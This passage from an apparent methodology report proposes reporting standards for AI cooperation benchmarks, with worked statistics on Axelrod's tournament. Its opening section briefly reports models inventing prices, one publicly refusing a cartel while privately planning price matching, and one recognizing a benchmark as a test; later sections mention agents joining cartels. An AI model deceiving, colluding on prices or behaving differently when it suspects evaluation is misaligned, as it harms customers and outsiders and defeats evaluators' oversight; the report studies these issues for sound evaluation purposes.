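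Reading an agent's stated reasons is another way to judge its disposition, and can reveal what its actions don't. Andon Labs uses models' private reasoning to distinguish lies from mistakes, which is how it caught Opus 5.5 inventing prices. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes Fable 5 publicly refusing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

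Agents' written reasons also seem to affect what they do. Fish and colleagues reset their pricing simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But this reasoning would have been easy to overlook in the original notes, since only 239 of their 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and a plan to avoid one sounds like ordinary business caution. Vaid also warns that reasoning can leave out the real causes of a choice. Comparing agents' behavior under different labels is therefore stronger evidence than what they wrote about those labels.

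Private reasoning is especially useful when it shows that an agent suspects a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the vending benchmark's paper during the benchmark itself. The model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. If it treated those customers well, that would be weak evidence of how it would treat real ones.

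## What a cooperation claim should report

A statement such as "this agent cooperates 91% of the time" leaves out most of the choices that produced the number. The reporting standard below would list them next to the score. It is a new proposal based on the failures described so far, and no benchmark has used it yet.

### The items

| What to report | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every co-player's name, version and weight, and why it is in the pool | Nobody notices that two mediocre entries decided the winner |
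| The full match-up table | Readers can't work out the score for the mix of co-players they expect |
| Cooperation rates with each type of co-player | An average of 55% hides 100% with cooperators and 10% with defectors |
| Self-play and cross-play, separately | Tit for Tat and an unconditional cooperator look identical |
| Results at several noise levels and match lengths, and what the agents knew about both | A winner under one setting passes for a winner in general |
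| The outcome of selection from many starting mixes | One lucky starting mix passes for what selection favors |
| Results with held-out co-players | Practice with the test's co-players passes for skill |
| At least two ranking rules, one of which ignores copies | A developer gains by entering more copies |
| Effects on everyone concerned, including people who don't play | A cartel gets a high score |
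| The same results for Always cooperate and Always defect | Nobody can tell whether the agent did better than a fixed move |

For a language model, "version" has to include the system prompt, the sampling settings, the surrounding software and whatever was in its memory at the start. Readers also need to know why the pool was chosen so that they can interpret the weights. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. In 12.3% of them, all the test items came from whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data. A pool of whichever models the researchers had access to is the same kind of sample. It may be the best they can do, but they should report that they chose the pool this way.

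The match-up table should give both players' payoffs and cooperation rates for every pair, along with the number of matches and the spread of results. *PopGen* (2026), a study of how to train agents for unfamiliar partners, shows why each pair's results should be reported. Its method did best with 14 of 16 held-out partners, but a rival method did better with the other two, both in a cooking game. An average over all 16 would have hidden those two exceptions.

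The last row of the table is motivated by a flaw in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some requests are impossible and the test counts an unchanged database as success. In a cooperation test, the equivalent of doing nothing is making the same move every round. If Always cooperate earns as much as a language model in the same pool, the test gives no evidence that the model can tell its co-players apart.

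Self-play is sometimes a reasonable guide to cross-play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests language models in Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok player and one to four o4-mini players tended to score in between. Older agents trained by trial and error, by contrast, did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. But the Grok and o4-mini result covers only one pair of models, and no player in Hanabi gains by exploiting a partner, so it doesn't justify leaving cross-play out of a test based on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

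The matches should include at least one continuation probability too low to make cooperation worthwhile, which most of the language-model tests described earlier lacked. Entering one agent twice under different names also helps, because any gap between the two scores must come from luck or a software fault. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples of the same model. Researchers should merge the two copies before they calculate the ranking.

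Effects on outsiders are the hardest item to standardize because they differ between settings. Tewolde argues that evaluations need to cover "who benefits and who bears the costs". At a minimum, a report can list the people affected, with "not measured" beside those the evaluation left out.

### Treating opponents as a sample

Readers usually want to know how an agent will do with new agents similar to those in the test. Statisticians have a standard way to handle the same problem with exam questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. Researchers can then compare two models' answers question by question, and the spread of the differences shows how much the overall difference between the models might change with new questions.

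The same method works with opponents in place of questions. The calculation below is new. It compares the top two programs in Axelrod's first tournament, using the scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint.

| Opponent | Tit for Tat | Tideman and Chieruzzi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight nice programs together | 4,790 | 4,793 | −3 |
| Graaskamp | 597 | 310 | +287 |
| Downing | 597 | 601 | −4 |
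| Feld | 280 | 271 | +9 |
| Joss | 225 | 213 | +12 |
| Tullock | 279 | 291 | −12 |
| Name withheld | 359 | 455 | −96 |
| Random | 441 | 573 | −132 |

(Against the eight nice programs, the differences are five zeros and three of −1.) Write d_k for the difference against opponent k. The mean lead over the 15 opponents is

$$\bar d = \frac{61}{15} = 4.07$$

points per match. The standard deviation of the differences and the standard error of the mean are

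$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (d_k-\bar d)^2}{14}} = 88.3, \qquad SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{15}} = 22.8$$

Tit for Tat leads by about 4 points, with a standard error of about 23. The usual 95% interval runs from about −45 to +53, so the tournament gives almost no information about which program would do better against a new set of similar opponents. If the lead and the spread stayed the same, it would take roughly 1,800 opponents to show that Tit for Tat was ahead.

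Comparing the two programs opponent by opponent already makes the estimate much more precise. Treating their averages as unrelated would give a standard error of 54, because it would ignore that both programs score badly against the same opponents.

Tit for Tat did win Axelrod's tournament. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Similarly, these two programs differ clearly in the tournament Axelrod held but not across the wider set of similar tournaments.

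Even when multi-agent benchmarks report error bars, these may not account for the choice of opponents. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) compares 12 language models over 480 three-player matches in ten board games. It computes its intervals by resampling matches while keeping the same ten games. The intervals show how much luck in the matches affected the scores, but not how the scores would change with 12 different models.

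The standard error of 23 is only a rough guide. Axelrod invited experts and didn't draw programs at random, so it's unclear what larger set his 15 opponents represent. The formula also works best when no single observation dominates, and Graaskamp accounts for nearly three quarters of the spread. A cruder check that avoids the formula is to repeatedly draw 15 opponents at random from the original 15, allowing repeats. Graaskamp is missing from 36% of the draws, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program comes out ahead in more than nine out of ten of the draws without Graaskamp.

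The standard error should account for opponents that resemble one another. Miller shows that when questions come in related groups, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one that treats them as independent. Several versions of one company's model also form a related group. Grouping the eight nice programs in Axelrod's tournament hardly changes the figure, because neither leader gained on the other against any of them, but grouping might matter more in a pool of language models.

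### The reversal threshold

A result can also depend on the proportions of the opponents already in the pool. This report proposes measuring that dependence with a reversal threshold, the smallest share of pool weight that must be moved between opponents to change which of two agents scores higher.

Let opponent k have weight p_k. The lead is then

$$L = \sum_k p_k d_k$$

Moving a share ε of the weight from opponent k to opponent m lowers the lead by ε(d_k − d_m). The quickest way to erase it is therefore to take weight from the opponent with the largest difference and give it to the one with the smallest. For Tit for Tat's lead over Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, those are Graaskamp and Random, and the threshold is

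$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{L}{d_{max}-d_{min}} = \frac{4.07}{287+132} = 0.0097$$

or about 1% of the pool's weight. This too is a new calculation. Each opponent starts with 6.67% of the weight. At the threshold, Graaskamp has 5.70% and Random has 7.64%, and the two leaders are tied. Any further shift in the same direction puts Tideman and Chieruzzi's program first.

The formula assumes that the first opponent has enough weight to remove the lead. If it doesn't, the calculation uses all of that opponent's weight and continues with the opponent that has the next-largest difference, until the lead is gone. If one agent scores higher against every opponent, there is no threshold, and the report should state this.

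A number like 1% is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the table gives both new measures for three of Tit for Tat's leads in the same tournament.

| Tit for Tat compared with | Lead per match | Standard error over opponents | Reversal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi (2nd) | 4.1 | 23 | 1.0% |
| Nydegger (3rd) | 18.7 | 34 | 3.2% |
| Random (15th) | 228.2 | 64 | 35% |

The data strongly support ranking Tit for Tat above playing at random, since more than a third of the weight would have to move to reverse that order, but they don't support ranking it above the runner-up. A ranking from first to fifteenth doesn't show this difference.

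Chatbot rankings provide a close precedent. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model. That figure isn't comparable with the 1% above, since one vote is a tiny part of the data and one opponent is a fifteenth of Axelrod's pool. Their method also identifies the votes responsible for inspection. Anyone reporting a reversal threshold should likewise name the opponents involved. If the result depends on Graaskamp and Random, readers can then decide whether either resembles anything an agent will meet in practice.

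### Why the worst mix says too little

The lowest score an agent could get with any mix of the opponents is just its score against its worst opponent. The score for a mix is a weighted average, which can't be lower than its lowest entry. If a report gave only this score for Tit for Tat in Axelrod's tournament, it would give the 225 points against Joss, and the other 14 results would make no difference.

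The same problem arises when comparing two agents. If each does better than the other against at least one opponent, either can come out ahead, depending on the mix of opponents. This is true of Tit for Tat and Random, so showing that some mix reverses the ranking doesn't tell us whether a lead is solid or fragile.

Limiting how far the weights may move is more informative. The next table, also a new calculation, shows the results when up to 10% of the weight can move.

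| | Original pool | Lowest after a 10% shift | Highest after a 10% shift | Lowest over all mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 504.5 | 467.0 | 540.2 | 225 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 | 461.7 | 537.3 | 213 |
| Tit for Tat's lead | +4.1 | −28.7 | +44.8 | −132 |

Each row uses its own worst or best shift, so the lead does not equal the difference between the two rows above it.

From the first two rows, a buyer can estimate that either program will average between about 460 and 540 points if the pool roughly resembles the opponents it will face, and that the choice of program matters less than the mix of opponents.

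The limit should reflect how wrong the weights could plausibly be. If a marketplace operator knows that the shares of different models shift by at most five percentage points in total from month to month, 5% is a sensible limit for next month's forecast. Without such information, researchers can report results for several limits and let readers choose. They should still report the worst single result separately if one bad encounter could do lasting damage, as it could for an agent with access to a bank account.

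### Wording the claim

Most overstatement happens when a result becomes a sentence. These four wordings need progressively broader evidence.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Cooperated with these agents" | A named pool, stated conditions, and cooperation rates for each co-player |
| "Cooperated with agents like these" | A description of the wider group, co-players drawn from it, and a standard error over co-players |
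| "Cooperated with unfamiliar agents, including new types" | Held-out co-players, with some whole types kept out of development |
| "Cooperated across this range of pools" | All of the above, and results that hold up under stated limits on reweighting, noise, match length and starting mix |

The unqualified, present-tense claim that an agent "cooperates" goes beyond all four. "Behaves responsibly" needs a different kind of evidence, so it isn't a fifth step. An agent that joins every cartel could meet the requirements of the last row, and an agent that refuses to join one may have a low cooperation rate.

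CoopEval provides a good claim to practice on, because the paper also prints the figures needed to qualify it. Tewolde and colleagues list among their highlights that "the Gemini 3 models we test perform the best overall". For repeated play and reputation, a fuller version would read:

> In four social dilemmas played repeatedly with the same co-players, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average payoffs in an equally weighted pool of six models. They scored 0.650 and 0.627, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.624, well within the margin of error. The Gemini models also led after selection from equal starting shares. But when partners changed every round and could see each other's recent moves, the Gemini models came fifth and sixth. All co-players came from the same six models, and the games had no outsiders who could be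 harmed.

This is still a claim of the first kind, about these agents. It's several times as long as the original but would still fit in an abstract. A company choosing an agent to deal with strangers would draw the opposite conclusion from it than from the original.

### What existing guidance covers

Much of the statistical advice that a cooperation benchmark needs already exists for question-based benchmarks, and the statistics are the same if each opponent is treated as a question. Few benchmarks follow that advice. Only 16.0% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. Tools are available, however, and *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library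 for paired and grouped comparisons.

Official guidance has focused on models that work alone. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft that covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for several additions, including repeated runs of each task, reworded prompts, and reports of the worst outcomes as well as the average. All three would improve a cooperation benchmark. In Princeton's tests of 14 models, reliability improved much less than accuracy, so a more capable agent may not be a more predictable partner.

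In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published similar advice for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and to say what their definition leaves out. But it excludes tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, all of which a cooperation benchmark usually involves.

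Zhu and colleagues wrote their checklist specifically for agent benchmarks. It covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the ability in question, whether the grading is correct, and whether the report is open about its flaws. All ten benchmarks they assessed had shortcomings in reporting. However, no item on the checklist covers who the other agents were. *PACE* (2026) does deal with groups of agents, but it is meant to test whether a group outperforms a single agent with similar resources. Its reporting rules therefore cover computing power, the single-agent baseline and the result for each test item.

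None of this guidance explains how to handle test items that react to the agent being tested. An exam question can be called easy or hard because it is the same for everyone. Graaskamp responded to what each program did, so it was an easy opponent for Tit for Tat and a hard one for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. Agents that earn more also attract more users, which changes the pool, and a defection lowers the co-player's payoff, whereas exam answers don't affect the set of questions or the other candidates.

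Tewolde's proposed "mechanism cards" come closest to filling the gap. A card would describe a system for supporting cooperation, such as a reputation record, much like the documents that companies publish with new models. It would list the system's requirements, its theoretical guarantees, its performance, and the safety failures testers saw. The items proposed here would complement the card by describing the agents that used the system in the test.

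NIST (2026) published a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents, and intends organizations to adapt it to their own applications. They could do so by adding rules for reporting co-players.

### Objections

The most practical objection is the amount of testing required. A pool of n agents has n(n + 1)/2 two-player match-ups, counting self-play, which is 21 for six agents and 210 for twenty. CoopEval's six models already made more than 50,000 decisions, and testing three noise levels at three match lengths would multiply the work by nine.

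But much of the standard takes almost no extra work. Reweighting, selection, alternative ranking rules, the standard error and the reversal threshold all use the match-up table and need no new matches. A new agent doesn't require a new tournament either, since testing it against 20 established co-players and itself takes 21 match-ups. For the sweeps, researchers could run the full pool under one set of conditions and a few representative co-players under the others. Axelrod's five representatives are a precedent, but they separated strong programs from weak ones without identifying the winner.

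Money spent on repeating matches may also do more good elsewhere. Adapting Miller's formula, the variance of an average over n opponents with K matches against each is

$$\frac{V_{between}+V_{within}/K}{n}$$

where V_between is the variation from one opponent to another and V_within is the luck in a single match. More repeats reduce only the luck. Against new opponents, Tit for Tat's lead would remain uncertain even with endless repeats, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which opponents are in the pool. Beyond the first few repeats, a tester with a fixed budget will often learn more by adding different co-players.

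There is often no natural pool of opponents, so a benchmark's choice of weights can be arbitrary. This is the best argument for publishing the match-up table. Someone who expects 70% of an agent's dealings to be with one model can then apply that weight and ignore the benchmark's own average. If that model isn't in the table, they will need new matches. When nobody can predict the mix of opponents, it is more honest to report a range of scores than a precise average based on weights that nobody believes.

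Buyers, journalists and regulators will still want a single number. A report can give them one if it names the opponent pool and doesn't present the number as a general grade for cooperation. Carmakers similarly quote fuel consumption for a stated driving cycle, and drivers understand that their own figure will differ. For Tit for Tat, the report could say "504.5 points a match in Axelrod's first pool, with a lead that reverses if 1% of the weight moves".

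Publishing the pool creates a more serious problem, because developers can train on it. *PopGen* gives an idea of how much this can raise scores. In one game, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, the method that keeps partners from several stages of training, earned an average team reward of 1.68 with their training partners and 0.93 with held-out partners. In another game, they earned 0.80 with both. The size of the advantage can't be predicted, so researchers should measure it by keeping some co-players private and reporting scores with both the public and private co-players.

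A public body could hold the private co-players. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST program that tests models on blind data not meant for training. The program is starting with image analysis, but the same arrangement could work for co-players. The report could then give only the private co-players' types and weights until the pool is retired.

A model may recognize that it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it recalled the vending benchmark's paper. Changing the payoffs, names and story makes recognition harder, but no reporting rule can prevent it. Where researchers can read a model's reasoning, they can report how often the model mentions being tested, and give separate cooperation rates for matches with and without such mentions. A difference between the rates would suggest that suspecting a test changes the model's strategy, but wouldn't prove it, because a co-player's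 strange behavior might cause both the suspicion and the change. Equal rates wouldn't rule out an effect, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

A comparison with real use would be more convincing. A company that has deployed an agent could use its own records to calculate how often the agent cooperated with each type of co-player, then compare those rates with the benchmark results. If the agent cooperated with 90% of conditional cooperators in the test but only 60% in deployment, the benchmark would have failed to predict the agent's behavior in deployment, whether or not the model had recognized that it was being tested.
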